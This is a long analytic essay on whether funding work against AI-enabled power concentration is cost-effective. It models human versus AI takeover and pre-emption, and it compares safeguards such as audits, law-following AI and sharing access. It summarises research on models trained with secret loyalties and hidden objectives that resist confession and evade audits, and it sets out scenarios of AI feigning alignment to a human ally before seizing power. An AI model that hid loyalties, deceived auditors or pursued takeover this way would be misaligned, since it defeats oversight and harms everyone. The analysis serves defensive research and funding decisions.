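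His prediction that AI systems will stay nice is the weakest part of his case, and he identifies the problem himself. He expects future training to consist largely of automated tasks such as programming, which reward an AI for finishing on time and not for caring about people. An AI driven mainly by habits learned this way might fill the future with something of little value to anyone. He still expects some kindness to survive, and suggests reinforcing it by training AI systems alongside simulated colleagues and customers.

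In the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader objected that a system trained heavily by trial and error could easily end up with goals that no human would recognise. Another argued that if alignment is hard, AI systems are more likely to seize power and the ones that do will have worse values. An estimate therefore shouldn't combine a pessimist's probability of AI takeover with an optimist's view of what AI rulers would be like.

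Commenters also argued about extinction. One said that almost no competent human wants everyone dead, while an AI with unpredictable goals might kill everyone as a side effect. A second replied that even the worst conquerors have needed other people, so nobody knows what one would do without that need. This commenter suggested that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced people with AI systems he liked better. The first commenter thought that, after food and safety, people mostly want love, respect or fear from other humans, and doubted that machines could replace those humans. The second expected AI companions to be more attractive and interesting than people.

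Historical evidence can't settle that argument, because nobody has ever held that kind of power. But the commenter who worried about extinction also made a stronger point, that survivors of a terrible regime have some chance of recovering, which extinction rules out. How much weight that has depends on whether the regime has made its rule permanent. Another reader disagreed, preferring extinction to rule by someone willing to inflict severe suffering.

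The human takeovers that extra work would prevent may also be less bad than the average human takeover. The most determined plotters may be the hardest to stop, while one good safeguard might deter a hesitant official who happens to end up in charge of a robot army. This is speculative, but if hesitant rulers are also kinder, a marginal estimate should use a lower severity.

### The pre-emption objection

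Davidson said that even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, its neglectedness would make a strong case for working on it. One reader thought this ignored the possibility that a human takeover would pre-empt an AI takeover. Much of the risk of AI takeover comes from competing developers who neglect safety to stay ahead. If someone seizes power and ends the race, that risk might disappear, and preventing the seizure could do more harm than good.

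If the pre-emption is complete, the calculation is:

net loss from a human takeover = *H* − (*q* × *A*)

Here *H* is the loss from a human takeover, *A* is the loss from an AI takeover, and *q* is the probability of an AI takeover if no human takes over first. If a human takeover loses 10% of the future and an AI takeover loses all of it, the net loss is 0.1 − *q*. When *q* is above 10%, this is negative, so the world is better off in expectation with the human takeover. The reader thought most people who had thought a lot about the risk would put *q* above 10%.

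If a human takeover instead loses half of the future's value, the sign flips only at 50%. In general, it flips when *q* equals *H* ÷ *A*. A participant in another online debate thought a misaligned AI might still achieve 10% to 30% of the future's possible value. If *A* is 0.8, in line with that estimate, the thresholds rise from 10% to 12.5% and from 50% to 62.5%. If Davidson is right that human takeover would be worse than AI takeover, *H* is larger than *A* and no probability of AI takeover is high enough to flip the sign.

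People's views on alignment tend to determine which side of the threshold they fall on. An optimist might put the chance of AI takeover at 5% and think it would be about as harmful as human takeover, so the objection has no force. A pessimist might put the chance at 50%, and the losses at 1 for AI takeover and 0.3 for human takeover. The net loss from human takeover is then −0.2, so by this formula the pessimist should want it to happen.

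Hadshar mentions two other benefits in her profile. A single ruler of the world would have no great power to fight, and if only one actor had dangerous AI, fewer people could use it to make bioweapons. If those risks would otherwise destroy 5% of the future in expectation (another invented figure), the 10% threshold falls to about 5%. But Hadshar argues that dictatorship isn't the only way to deal with these risks. Regulation, international agreements and better alignment research might reduce them with much less harm, so even a pessimist should compare a human takeover with those options before welcoming it.

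### What if some of the risk of AI takeover remains?

Complete pre-emption is a strong assumption. Let *s* be the probability that AI systems take over anyway after a human has seized power. The formula then becomes:

net loss = (1 − *s*) × *H* + (*s* × *A*) − (*q* × *A*)

The first two terms are the expected loss after a human takeover, and the last is what the world would have lost without one. These examples set *A* at 1:

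| Loss from human takeover (*H*) | AI takeover risk without it (*q*) | AI takeover risk after it (*s*) | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 15% | +0.035 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 40% | +0.26 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0% | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 30% | +0.05 |

If the loss is 0.1 and the risk of AI takeover is 20%, a human takeover has to remove at least 44% of that risk to be a net benefit.

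The participants disagreed about how much risk a coup would remove. One accepted that the remaining risk would be much lower, partly because a coup ends the race within the country. Another expected reckless competition between countries to continue. The first replied that AI must already be very capable by the time it can help someone seize a country, so a country with a big lead could probably end the international race too. The first also argued that a leader who had just staged a coup at home would be willing to try. But if two countries were nearly level, a coup in one would leave the other racing. The objection is therefore much stronger for a coup in a country that is far ahead.

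They also disagreed about what a successful coup would imply about alignment. If AI systems seize a country and hand it to the plotter who asked them to, alignment seems to be working, and an AI takeover probably wasn't very likely even without the coup. Successful human takeovers would then mostly replace futures in which nobody would have taken over, so *q* should be lower than a general estimate of AI takeover risk.

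The other participant suspected that a misaligned AI might keep using its human ally for some time before getting rid of him. They also thought that a society that had failed to prevent a coup, even though almost everyone wanted to, had probably neglected basic alignment work too. Both are reasons to expect a higher risk of AI takeover, although the second raises the risk with or without the coup.

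The case of the human ally could count as a human takeover or an AI takeover, depending partly on how the terms are defined. Either way, a president whom AI systems are using only until they can replace him hasn't prevented an AI takeover.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson agreed that his original statement assumed that work against human takeover wouldn't affect the risk of AI takeover, and that people should be very cautious about reducing one risk by increasing the other. But he didn't think efforts to reduce the two risks usually conflict, and gave three general reasons.

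One is that the possibility of human takeover makes the race worse. If the winner might gain personal control over everyone else, winning is worth more and coming second is much more frightening, so developers and governments have more reason to take risks. This increases the danger of AI takeover even if nobody attempts a coup. The objection leaves this effect out because the formula starts after someone has won.

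Davidson also worries that misaligned AI systems could exploit ambitious people. He compares this to the conquistadors, who helped local groups gain power over one another and then took it for themselves. He told 80,000 Hours that an AI system that only pretends to share a person's aims might help him seize power, encourage him to use the system in the army, and later take over. He gave AXRP a similar example of a president who wrongly believes his robot soldiers are aligned. In such cases *s* may be higher than *q*, as in the fourth row of the table. There, the loss under the ruler alone would be 10% of the future, but a 40% chance that AI systems take over from him raises the expected loss to 46%.

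His last reason is that plotters would make it easier for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. They might train AI systems to hide their loyalties and deceive auditors, put them into the army without proper safeguards, or follow AI-written plans that they don't fully understand. They also couldn't ask many people to supervise the AI systems, because most people would oppose the plot.

This may be the most important of the three, because work against coups mostly prevents attempts, and an attempt can fail or lead to an AI takeover instead of a human one. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Without a coup attempt, the risk of AI takeover is 5% if alignment is easy and 55% if it is hard, or 30% overall. If alignment is easy, an attempt succeeds 80% of the time, and when it fails, the risk of AI takeover stays at 5%. If alignment is hard, an attempt succeeds 10% of the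 time, and the AI systems keep power for themselves the other 90%.

With a loss of 0.1 for human takeover, 1 for AI takeover and complete pre-emption whenever the plotter succeeds, the expected losses are:

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coup attempt | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Coup attempt | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Preventing the attempt saves a fifth of the future, because most of the damage comes from attempts that hand power to AI systems. Someone making the original objection would compare a loss of 0.1 with a 30% risk and conclude instead that the coup is worth having. The saving depends heavily on the assumption that a failed attempt in the hard case leaves a 90% risk of AI takeover. If that risk were 55%, the average loss with an attempt would be about 0.30, the same as without one, and preventing the attempt would achieve almost nothing.

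So the objection is strong for someone who thinks that human rule would be much less bad than AI rule, that AI takeover is likely even in worlds where a plotter could control his AI systems, that a new ruler could stop foreign competitors, and that coup attempts are not especially likely to go wrong. The last two seem the most doubtful. Hadshar's profile concludes only that it isn't clear whether power concentration would increase or reduce the other risks from AI on balance.

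The objection also applies to some projects more than others. If each human takeover were a net benefit worth 0.1 of the future's value, a rule that only reduced the risk of human takeover, by five basis points, would reduce the future's value by half a basis point. An alignment audit that reduced the risk of human takeover by the same amount, but also reduced the risk of AI takeover by two basis points, would still increase the future's value by 1.5 basis points. Davidson's clearest example of a conflict between the two risks is merging all AI development into one project, which he guesses would make human takeover more likely and AI takeover less likely. A funder deciding whether to oppose such a merger has to answer the pre-emption question.

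## What decides how tractable the problem looks?

Even a likely and terrible outcome is a poor target for funding if extra work can't make it less likely. Nobody has published a numerical estimate of how much extra work could reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration. Judging by the arguments on each side, such an estimate would depend largely on whether the work would lead companies and governments to adopt safeguards they would otherwise have skipped, and whether a powerful person could then remove them.

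### Reasons for hope and doubt

Almost everyone would lose from AI-enabled power concentration, including most people who are powerful today. 80,000 Hours counts this as a main reason for optimism, since a ruler who gained unchecked power would push aside generals, senators and rival company heads. Forethought adds that today's leaders don't know who will be in a position to seize power later, so they have a reason to support safeguards that bind everyone. That reason weakens as the uncertainty shrinks, because the head of a company that is already far ahead knows that weak safeguards would benefit them. This is therefore mostly an argument for acting early.

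A shared interest also doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. Most people living under a dictatorship would be better off without it, but they often can't coordinate to end it. 80,000 Hours worries that people might not even see power slipping away.

There are also concrete things to do already, which is another reason for hope. AI companies could train their systems to obey the law, audit them for secret loyalties, and tighten security. Governments could require transparency, protect whistleblowers, and write contracts that don't give either the government or the company full control of a system. Several of these measures would also make an AI takeover less likely.

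Hadshar finds it promising that such a young field can already list plausible measures, but she says it isn't clear how much of the problem they would solve together. Forethought is more confident about coups and thinks countermeasures could reduce that risk to very low levels if work on them starts now. The two views are compatible because coups are a narrower problem. Measures that can stop a coup, such as robot soldiers that refuse illegal orders, wouldn't keep a company from growing richer than most countries.

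The main reason to doubt that the problem is tractable is that the forces pushing towards concentration may be too strong. If AI replaces most workers, ordinary people lose much of their bargaining power, whatever safeguards are in place. And if an intelligence explosion gave one developer vastly better systems than anyone else, that developer alone might decide what happened next.

People in power could also remove safeguards that got in their way. Forethought accepts this but gives reasons to think many safeguards would last. A government can't change an AI system's terms of service without the company's agreement. Ending transparency would hurt other powerful people, who might resist. It is also harder to find an excuse to scrap a security measure that barely slows researchers down.

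Forethought's other reason is that many people might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. If so, safeguards could prevent most attempts even if a determined plotter could defeat them. This seems plausible, but nobody knows what share of future plotters would be opportunists. The point about terms of service also looks weaker for a head of state, who can threaten a company with regulation or switch to another provider.

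### Why Clare was gloomier than Hadshar

In his 2024 profile of stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare said progress seemed hard because most of his readers couldn't influence the wars, uprisings and failed successions that bring such regimes down, and would run serious risks if they tried. Hadshar is more hopeful in the 2025 profile, largely because it looks at an earlier stage, when people are still deciding how to build and govern AI. At that stage, an engineer might well persuade her employer to log how executives use its models.

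The profiles disagree less about what to do. Clare also suggested working on AI governance, such as legal or technical limits that would stop one person from controlling a large army of autonomous weapons. His other suggestions were to study the dangers of global institutions, develop technologies that protect individuals, and defend democracy.

They also measure progress against different outcomes. Suppose democracies adopt a safeguard that cuts the risk from their own leaders and companies by 10%. If all the risk comes from democracies, the total falls by 10%. But if 60% (an invented figure) of the risk of stable totalitarianism comes from existing autocracies, which wouldn't adopt the safeguard, the total falls by only 4%. So the same work can look more tractable as a defence against coups than against stable totalitarianism.

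### Turning the judgement into a calculation

These arguments can go into an estimate of relative risk reduction, the share of the existing risk that a piece of work removes:

relative risk reduction = (share of the risk the measure touches × chance that the extra work gets it adopted × chance that it survives a powerful opponent × reduction if it holds) − any risk it adds

Suppose a $10M programme promotes a safeguard that addresses 30% of the risk. The programme raises the chance that the safeguard is adopted by two percentage points. If adopted, the safeguard has a 50% chance of surviving, and if it survives, it cuts the part of the risk it addresses by 30%. The programme then reduces the total risk by an expected 0.09% (30% × 2% × 50% × 30%). These inputs are illustrative, and someone who knows the field could reasonably choose very different ones.

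The 2% is the amount the programme adds to the chance of adoption. If companies had a 40% chance of adopting the safeguard anyway, the programme raises it to 42%. Bringing adoption forward by two years also counts, but only to the extent that someone might seize power in those two years.

If the programme also adds 0.1% to the risk, the total becomes −0.01%, and the world would be slightly safer without the programme. A one in 100 chance that publicity raises the risk by a tenth would be enough to add 0.1%. Nobody could observe an effect that small, or the 0.09% benefit, so a funder can't wait for the results to show whether the programme helped or harmed.

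The added risk can come from the work or from the safeguard itself. A report could give ideas to an ambitious official even if nobody follows its recommendations, whereas a safeguard's side effects cause harm only if it is adopted. In the example, an adopted safeguard reduces the risk by 4.5% on average (30% × 50% × 30%). If it also had a side effect that raised the risk by 5%, promoting it more successfully would increase the overall risk.

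The inputs also depend on each other. Forethought notes that laws are hard to establish but hard to remove, while company policies are easy to establish and easy to remove. To use invented numbers, a campaign to change a company policy might have a 10% chance of succeeding, and the new policy a 20% chance of surviving. A campaign to pass a law might have a 3% chance of succeeding, and the law an 80% chance of surviving. The overall chances of lasting change are 2% and 2.4%, so the two campaigns are about equally good. Combining the policy's chance of adoption with the law's chance of survival would wrongly give 8%.

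The chance that a safeguard survives should also be estimated for cases where someone is trying to seize power. Suppose a safeguard would last 80% of the time at a company whose leaders have no such plans, but only 10% of the time at a company whose chief does. The relevant figure is 10%, which would reduce the 0.09% to 0.018%.

### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

Alignment audits have more experimental evidence than any other proposed measure. Secret loyalties vary a lot, so it matters which kind an experiment tests. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues, distinguishes them by how broadly they activate and how much discretion the system has. They range from a fixed trigger that sets off a fixed action to a system that judges for itself when and how to help the person it serves.

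In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, one group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four other teams that tried to identify it succeeded. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training by exploiting flaws in how developers grade a model. A tool that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the American think tank FAI, stresses that the teams' success depended on the access they had.

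This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to look for, and they examined only one model, whose objective had nothing to do with serving a particular person. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and used an AI agent as the auditor. One of the behaviours was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. All the models had extra training not to confess.

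The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and it succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation and 58% with the best tool. These averages cover behaviors from flattery to faked citations, so they aren't a detection rate for secret loyalties. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded about 51% of the time on the easiest group and 22% on the hardest, and nobody knows which group a real plotter's system would resemble.

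Tools that looked inside the models did worse than the best tools that didn't, which seems to contradict the earlier experiment. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use good evidence or followed false leads, so better auditors might get more out of the same tools.

The Future of Life Institute funded a more direct test, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Lamerton and Roger trained three small models to encourage users towards extreme harmful acts that would favour a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. The models did so in about 70% of conversations where those circumstances were present, and hardly ever in other conversations.

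When the auditors didn't know which politician a model was loyal to, none of their five ways of questioning it revealed the loyalty. An automated auditor also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones. When the auditors knew the politician's name, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers, and the other methods mostly did worse.

Even if each answer has only a 10% chance of revealing the loyalty, an auditor who gets 20 independent answers has an 88% chance of seeing at least one that does. Recognising that answer is harder, because the auditor wouldn't know what had been planted, as the researchers did when they checked the answers. But the result suggests that asking repeatedly might help once auditors suspect the right person.

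Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that defenders have an advantage because a secret loyalty has to serve someone, and there aren't many plausible candidates. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing possible beneficiaries and circumstances systematically, but warn that this would soon become too expensive. With 50 suspects, 200 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination (the first two numbers are invented), auditors would need 200,000 conversations, so they would have to start with the most worrying suspects.

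Examining the training data worked better than questioning the finished models. Another AI system rated how concerning samples of the data looked. When an eighth of the data was tainted, five of the seven samples it rated most concerning were tainted. When only about 3% of the data was tainted, one of the three samples it rated most concerning was. Finding even one tainted sample could be enough to start an investigation, but these counts are very small, and a more skilful attacker might write data that looks innocent. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also points out that someone with access to the training process could compromise the monitor itself.

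These experiments help estimate only part of one input, the reduction if the measure holds. Suppose audits detect half of all secret loyalties, companies act on 80% of the findings, and a third of the plotters they expose find another way to seize power. The reduction would be about 27%, not 50%. It could also be higher, because the prospect of an audit might deter some people from trying.

Researchers still don't know whether current methods can build broader loyalties. Lamerton and Roger didn't test methods that look inside a model, which worked in the earlier experiment and might find what their auditors missed. Kwon and colleagues report that a frontier model already in use systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model can favour one person's opinions after release, though it isn't necessarily a secret loyalty,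 which someone has to create on purpose.

The experiments can't show how much of the risk comes from secret loyalties, whether a grant would lead more companies to run audits or, most worryingly, whether the audits would survive. Forethought wants independent auditors to see the training data, code and development records, but the senior executives it considers the most dangerous insiders may be able to refuse them access. If one company were far ahead, it might also be the only one able to audit its systems. It would probably use AI to do so, and that AI might have the same secret loyalty.

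### AI that follows the law

Audits address only one route to power. Law-following AI could address a much larger share of the risk, because it would refuse illegal orders from anyone, including its owner. For example, robot soldiers wouldn't attack a parliament, and AI hackers wouldn't break into an army's command system. 80,000 Hours would like more people to work on this, and names *Law-Following AI* by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues as the main paper on it.

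But the law doesn't always give a clear answer. In a constitutional crisis, two people may both claim to be the lawful president, and Forethought says it isn't clear how an AI system should decide between their claims. Some dangerous acts might not be illegal. Planting a secret loyalty could be one of them, so companies would need to separately train their systems to refuse it.

A plot can also consist mostly of legal tasks. Lobbying is legal, and finding a weakness in software is the first step in fixing it as well as exploiting it. An AI system given only one task at a time may be unable to detect the plot. Forethought therefore suggests that companies keep logs and look for suspicious patterns across many sessions, which would make law-following AI more effective but more expensive.

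A head of state has another option, which is to change what the law allows. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first and check only minimally whether they are legal, and the courts let him. Law-following AI is therefore likely to work better against a sudden coup than against a leader who dismantles the checks on his power one at a time. If it halved the first risk but cut the second by only 10%, and the two were equally large, the overall reduction would be 30%. (All three numbers are invented.)

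Companies will resist rules that make their AI systems refuse too much ordinary work, and someone plotting to seize power could use the same complaint as an excuse to remove the rules. A grant that reduced these refusals could therefore make the rules more likely to be adopted and to stay in place, which is a good reason to fund technical research as well as advocacy.

Law-following AI could add to the risk mainly by helping a government enforce laws too thoroughly. Governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. A head of state with unlimited AI officials could investigate every opponent for every minor offence without asking anyone to break the law. This danger comes from cheap AI labour in general, but a reputation for being law-abiding might make people more willing to let AI systems do such work.

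### Sharing the strongest systems

A small group gains less from powerful AI if its opponents have it too. Forethought thinks the right amount of sharing depends on what the systems can do:

- Companies should usually share systems that are good at strategy widely, ideally with the public. If that is too dangerous, all political parties and some foreign governments should still have access.
- People who secure critical systems should get cyber capabilities before anyone else does.
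- Employees and auditors should have access to AI that does AI research, so that nobody can build a secret loyalty too sophisticated for others to detect.
- Military capabilities should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee them.

Sharing access to AI models could reduce the risk from exclusive access and make audits more effective. It would do less to reduce the risk from a robot army that already obeys the head of state. The distribution of computing power also matters, since a legislature that can run a hundred copies of a model can't compete with a company that can run a million.

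Companies already sell much of what they build, so a funder should count only the access that companies wouldn't have given anyway. A company can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download, so that kind of sharing should last. Access for auditors or legislators is easier to end, and it is worth much less once the company has a better model that it doesn't share.

The obvious drawback is that terrorists and hostile states might get access too. Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is very high if only one actor has a dangerous capability, and that sharing it with several trusted parties is a reasonable compromise. Giving nobody access works only if nobody can get around the restrictions, because a single person who did would have exclusive access.

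This harm mostly belongs to a different problem, so a funder has to convert it to a common unit before subtracting it from the benefit. Suppose sharing a model cuts the risk of AI-enabled power concentration by two basis points but raises the risk of an engineered pandemic by one. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the pandemic would be less than twice as bad as the power concentration.

With invented inputs, and with any harm to other problems already converted, the three measures might compare like this:

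| | Audits | Law-following AI | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk touched | 25% | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that the extra work gets it adopted | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| Chance that it survives | 40% | 25% | 80% |
| Reduction if it holds | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Reduction before added risk | 0.24% | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| Added risk | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| Total | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.13% |

Sharing ranks first before the added risk is counted and last afterward. Audits rank well even though they address the smallest share of the risk, because a grant is more likely to get them adopted. A measure that would solve most of the problem can easily be a worse use of funding than a modest one that a company is nearly ready to try.

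### When a safeguard helps another plotter

Some added risk comes from shifting the danger from one group to another. In Hadshar's example, government oversight restrains company leaders but helps officials. Audits can have the same effect. According to FAI's *Conflict of Interest*, the only American agencies in a position to check models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has enormous leverage over the companies that build the models. A president who wanted a model to serve him might then control both its developers and its auditors.

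An estimate of the value of oversight should therefore include its effect on every group that might seize power. Suppose company leaders account for 50% of the risk, officials for 40% and everyone else for 10%. If strict oversight cuts the risk from company leaders by 20%, total risk falls by 10%. But if it also raises the risk from officials by 15%, that adds back 6%, so the net reduction is 4%, not the 10% found by counting only the effect on company leaders.

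If officials instead accounted for 60% of the risk and company leaders for 30%, the same oversight would remove 6% and add 9%, so it would increase the total risk. People who study the problem disagree about which group is more dangerous, so they could agree on how oversight would affect each group and still disagree about whether to support it.

Estimates should also discount the benefit and the harm separately for the chance that the oversight survives. A company chief has strong reasons to fight the oversight and might get rid of it in half the cases where it matters, while an official who plans to use it would want to keep it. In the first example, the benefit then falls to 5% while the harm stays at 6%, so the oversight makes things slightly worse overall.

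The details of the safeguard can change this. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. If shared oversight raised the risk from officials by only 5%, it would add 2% to the total risk instead of 6%. The net effect would then be a 3% reduction, even with the lower benefit. A funder might therefore do more good by paying to improve a proposal than by paying for a bigger campaign to pass it.

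Defensive technologies raise the same issue. Clare says cybersecurity tools could help people resist totalitarianism, but notes that a totalitarian state could also use them to stop other countries from disrupting dangerous AI development within its borders. A funder would have to judge whether dissidents or the state would gain more from a given tool, and the answer may differ by country.

### Does it matter that so few people have tried?

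A field with a few dozen people might still have easy successes that nobody has tried for yet. Or, as Clare put it, "maybe nobody's working on this problem for a reason." A funder can't learn much about which is true from the lack of past work.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem is tractable. She also thinks that 60% of tractable problems like this one would have few people working on them, compared with 70% of intractable ones, because people avoid hopeless causes. Learning that few people work on the problem should lower her estimate to about 46%. If she swapped the two percentages because she thought intractable problems attract more people, her estimate should rise to about 54%. Neither change should affect a grant much.

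For AI-enabled power concentration, the change should probably be even smaller. AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials have only recently begun to seem close, so the field would be small whether or not the problem was tractable. A long record of failure would be much stronger evidence. If 1,000 people had worked on a problem for 20 years without success, and the donor thought this would happen to 10% of tractable problems and 90% of intractable ones, her estimate of the chance that the problem is tractable should fall from 50% to 10%.

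The neglectedness factor already gives each extra person more weight when a field is small, so raising the tractability estimate for the same reason counts the field's size twice.

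## How much does the conclusion change when the inputs change?

A short formula combines the probability of AI-enabled power concentration with what a programme could do about it:

cost per basis point = programme cost ÷ (probability in basis points × relative risk reduction)

The invented $10M programme from the discussion of tractability removes 0.09% of the total risk. If that risk is 0.3% (30 basis points), as in Clare's calculation, the programme removes 0.027 basis points, at about $370M per basis point. If the risk is 10%, Davidson's guess for a coup in the United States, it removes 0.9 basis points, at about $11M each. At Clare's earlier figure of 1 in 30,000, the cost would be about $33bn per basis point.

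The model here is illustrative because nobody seems to have published one like it for power concentration. Its inputs are invented, except those that come from a named person.

### Which inputs matter most

Suppose the probability is 2%, so the same programme costs about $56M per basis point. The 0.09% is itself the product of four inputs. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values:

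| Input | Starting value | Range | Cost per basis point across the range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance that a safeguard is adopted | 2% | 0.2% to 10% | $556M to $11M | 50 |
| Probability of power concentration | 2% | 0.3% to 10% | $370M to $11M | 33 |
| Chance that the safeguard survives | 50% | 10% to 80% | $278M to $35M | 8 |
| Share of the risk it addresses | 30% | 10% to 60% | $167M to $28M | 6 |
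| Reduction if it holds | 30% | 15% to 60% | $111M to $28M | 4 |

Doubling any of these inputs halves the cost, so their ranking depends only on how unsure people are about each one. Someone who thought the last input could be anywhere from 1% to 60% would rank it first.

A basis point costs about $111bn if every input is at the bottom of its range and about $350,000 if every input is at the top, a difference of a factor of about 320,000. But it's unlikely that all five inputs are at the same extreme. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the inputs are independent, and the uncertainty about each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then the 90% range for the cost spans a factor of about 440.

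Research on how much the programme changes adoption would probably help more than research on how well the safeguard works. Knowing the exact effect on adoption would narrow the range from 440-fold to about 106-fold, while knowing exactly how well the safeguard works if it holds would narrow it only to about 375-fold. The experiments with secret loyalties mostly address how well audits work, not adoption.

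When the probability is uncertain, a funder should divide the cost by the average risk reduction, rather than average the costs per basis point. For example, if the probability is equally likely to be 0.3% or 10%, $10M removes either 0.027 or 0.9 basis points. The average is 0.46, so the expected cost is about $22M per basis point. Averaging the two costs per basis point, $370M and $11M, would give about $190M, which is too high.

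Any risk that the programme adds needs separate treatment because it is subtracted from the benefit. With a 2% probability, the programme removes 0.18 basis points if it does no harm. If it also raises the risk by 0.08%, the net reduction is 0.01% and the cost rises to $500M per basis point. If it raises the risk by 0.10%, the cost becomes −$500M per basis point, so a ranking from lowest to highest cost would put the harmful programme first. Basis points removed per $10M are safer to compare because they fall from 0.18 to 0.02 and then to −0.02 as the added risk grows.

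### Where the sign flips

To compare this with work against extinction, divide the cost per basis point by the net severity of power concentration, where extinction has a severity of 1. Net severity is the loss from a human takeover minus the expected loss from any AI takeover it pre-empts. The table starts from $56M per basis point, and assumes that pre-emption is complete and that an AI takeover would be as bad as extinction:

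| Chance of AI takeover without a human takeover | Cost if human takeover loses 50% of the future | Cost if it loses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $123M | $1.1bn |
| 20% | $185M | Harmful |
| 45% | $1.1bn | Harmful |
| 60% | Harmful | Harmful |

In the middle column, raising the chance of AI takeover from 5% to 20% increases the cost by only half, but raising it from 45% to 60% makes the work harmful. A small disagreement about the chance of AI takeover can therefore reverse the conclusion about a grant, even though a large one may not affect it.

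A funder who isn't sure which side of the threshold they are on should average the net severities, weighted by probability. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that the first row is right and a 30% chance that the last one is. If human takeover loses half of the future, the two net severities are 0.45 and −0.1, which average 0.285, so the work is still worth doing at about $195M. If human takeover loses only a tenth, the net severities are 0.05 and −0.5, which average −0.115, so the work is harmful in expectation.

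### Why independent averages mislead

People often estimate the average probability and the average risk reduction separately and then multiply them. This gives the right answer only if the two are uncorrelated.

Multiplying average inputs can overstate a programme's effect if the programme works less well where the risk is higher. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, the risk of power concentration is 1% and a programme removes 1% of that risk, or 0.01 percentage points. In the other, the risk is 19% and the same programme removes only 0.01% of it, or 0.0019 percentage points. The average risk is 10% and the average reduction is 0.505%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.0505 percentage points. But the programme removes an average of about 0.006 percentage points, roughly an eighth of that. If it costs $10M, it costs about $17M per basis point of risk removed, not the $2M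 calculated from the averages.

The general formula is:

expected reduction = average probability × average relative reduction + covariance

The covariance is positive when the two inputs tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Here it is about −0.045 percentage points, which cancels most of the 0.0505.

Although the dangerous world accounts for about 95% of the risk in this example, 84% of the programme's benefit comes in the safer world. A funder who planned mainly for the dangerous world would therefore be focusing on the one where her money achieves less.

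An intelligence explosion could easily combine high risk with low tractability. It might give one developer a huge lead within months, which would raise the risk. It would also leave less time to pass laws, and auditors with older AI systems might be unable to understand the newest ones. A company that had agreed to share its systems with Congress might build three better generations before Congress received the first. If AI progresses slowly, rivals can catch up and legislators can learn from mistakes, so the risk is lower and extra work may achieve more.

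The correlation could also go the other way. If one developer is far ahead, persuading that company to adopt a safeguard might address most of the risk, whereas in a slower world a campaigner would have to persuade ten companies. Institutions with more time might also adopt the safeguards without a grant. And if most plotters are opportunists, weak security could make the risk both high and cheap to reduce.

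Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 19% or 1%, and the programme removes 1% of the risk in the first case and 0.01% in the second. It then reduces the risk by an average of about 0.095 percentage points, nearly twice the result of multiplying the average risk by the average effect. If the two effects are swapped, ignoring the correlation in this way makes the programme look about eight times as effective as it is. It's better to estimate the risk and the programme's effect together in each of a few complete scenarios, and average only at the end.

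### What would have to be true?

In a break-even test, a funder calculates how much a programme would have to reduce the risk to be worth the money, rather than guessing how much it would, and then judges whether that reduction is believable.

Researchers have used this method for terrorism, where nobody knows how many attacks a security measure prevents. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* applies it to the growth in American domestic counterterrorism spending after September 11, 2001. It calculates how many attacks the measures would have to avert to justify their cost, using a range of possible losses from an attack and a range of possible risk reductions. Readers can then compare that number with how often attacks happen. There is no record of how often AI-enabled power concentration happens, so readers have to judge the result by reasoning about how companies and governments behave.

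Suppose a funder can reduce extinction risk by one basis point for $100M elsewhere, and thinks power concentration has a net severity of 0.5. To do equally well, a $10M programme has to remove 0.2 basis points of power concentration risk:

| Probability of power concentration | Relative reduction that breaks even | Added chance of adoption that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.67% | 15 percentage points |
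| 2% | 0.10% | 2.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.4 percentage points |

The last column uses the starting values for the other inputs. It gives the funder a question that is much easier to answer. Someone who has worked at an AI company probably has no idea whether a programme would cut the total risk by 0.1%, but they may have a view on whether spending $10M to develop and promote an audit would make the company 2 or 15 percentage points more likely to adopt it.

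The $100M alternative makes this a hard test. A government can use a much easier one if it only wants to know whether a programme is worth its cost. US agencies generally value a life at around $10M when they set safety rules, so the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. In the earlier example that counted only people alive now, power concentration was about 6% as bad as everyone dying. If its probability is 2%, the expected loss to Americans is about $4 trillion. The $10M programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.00025%. If it cuts the risk by 0.09%, its benefits are worth about 370 times its cost.

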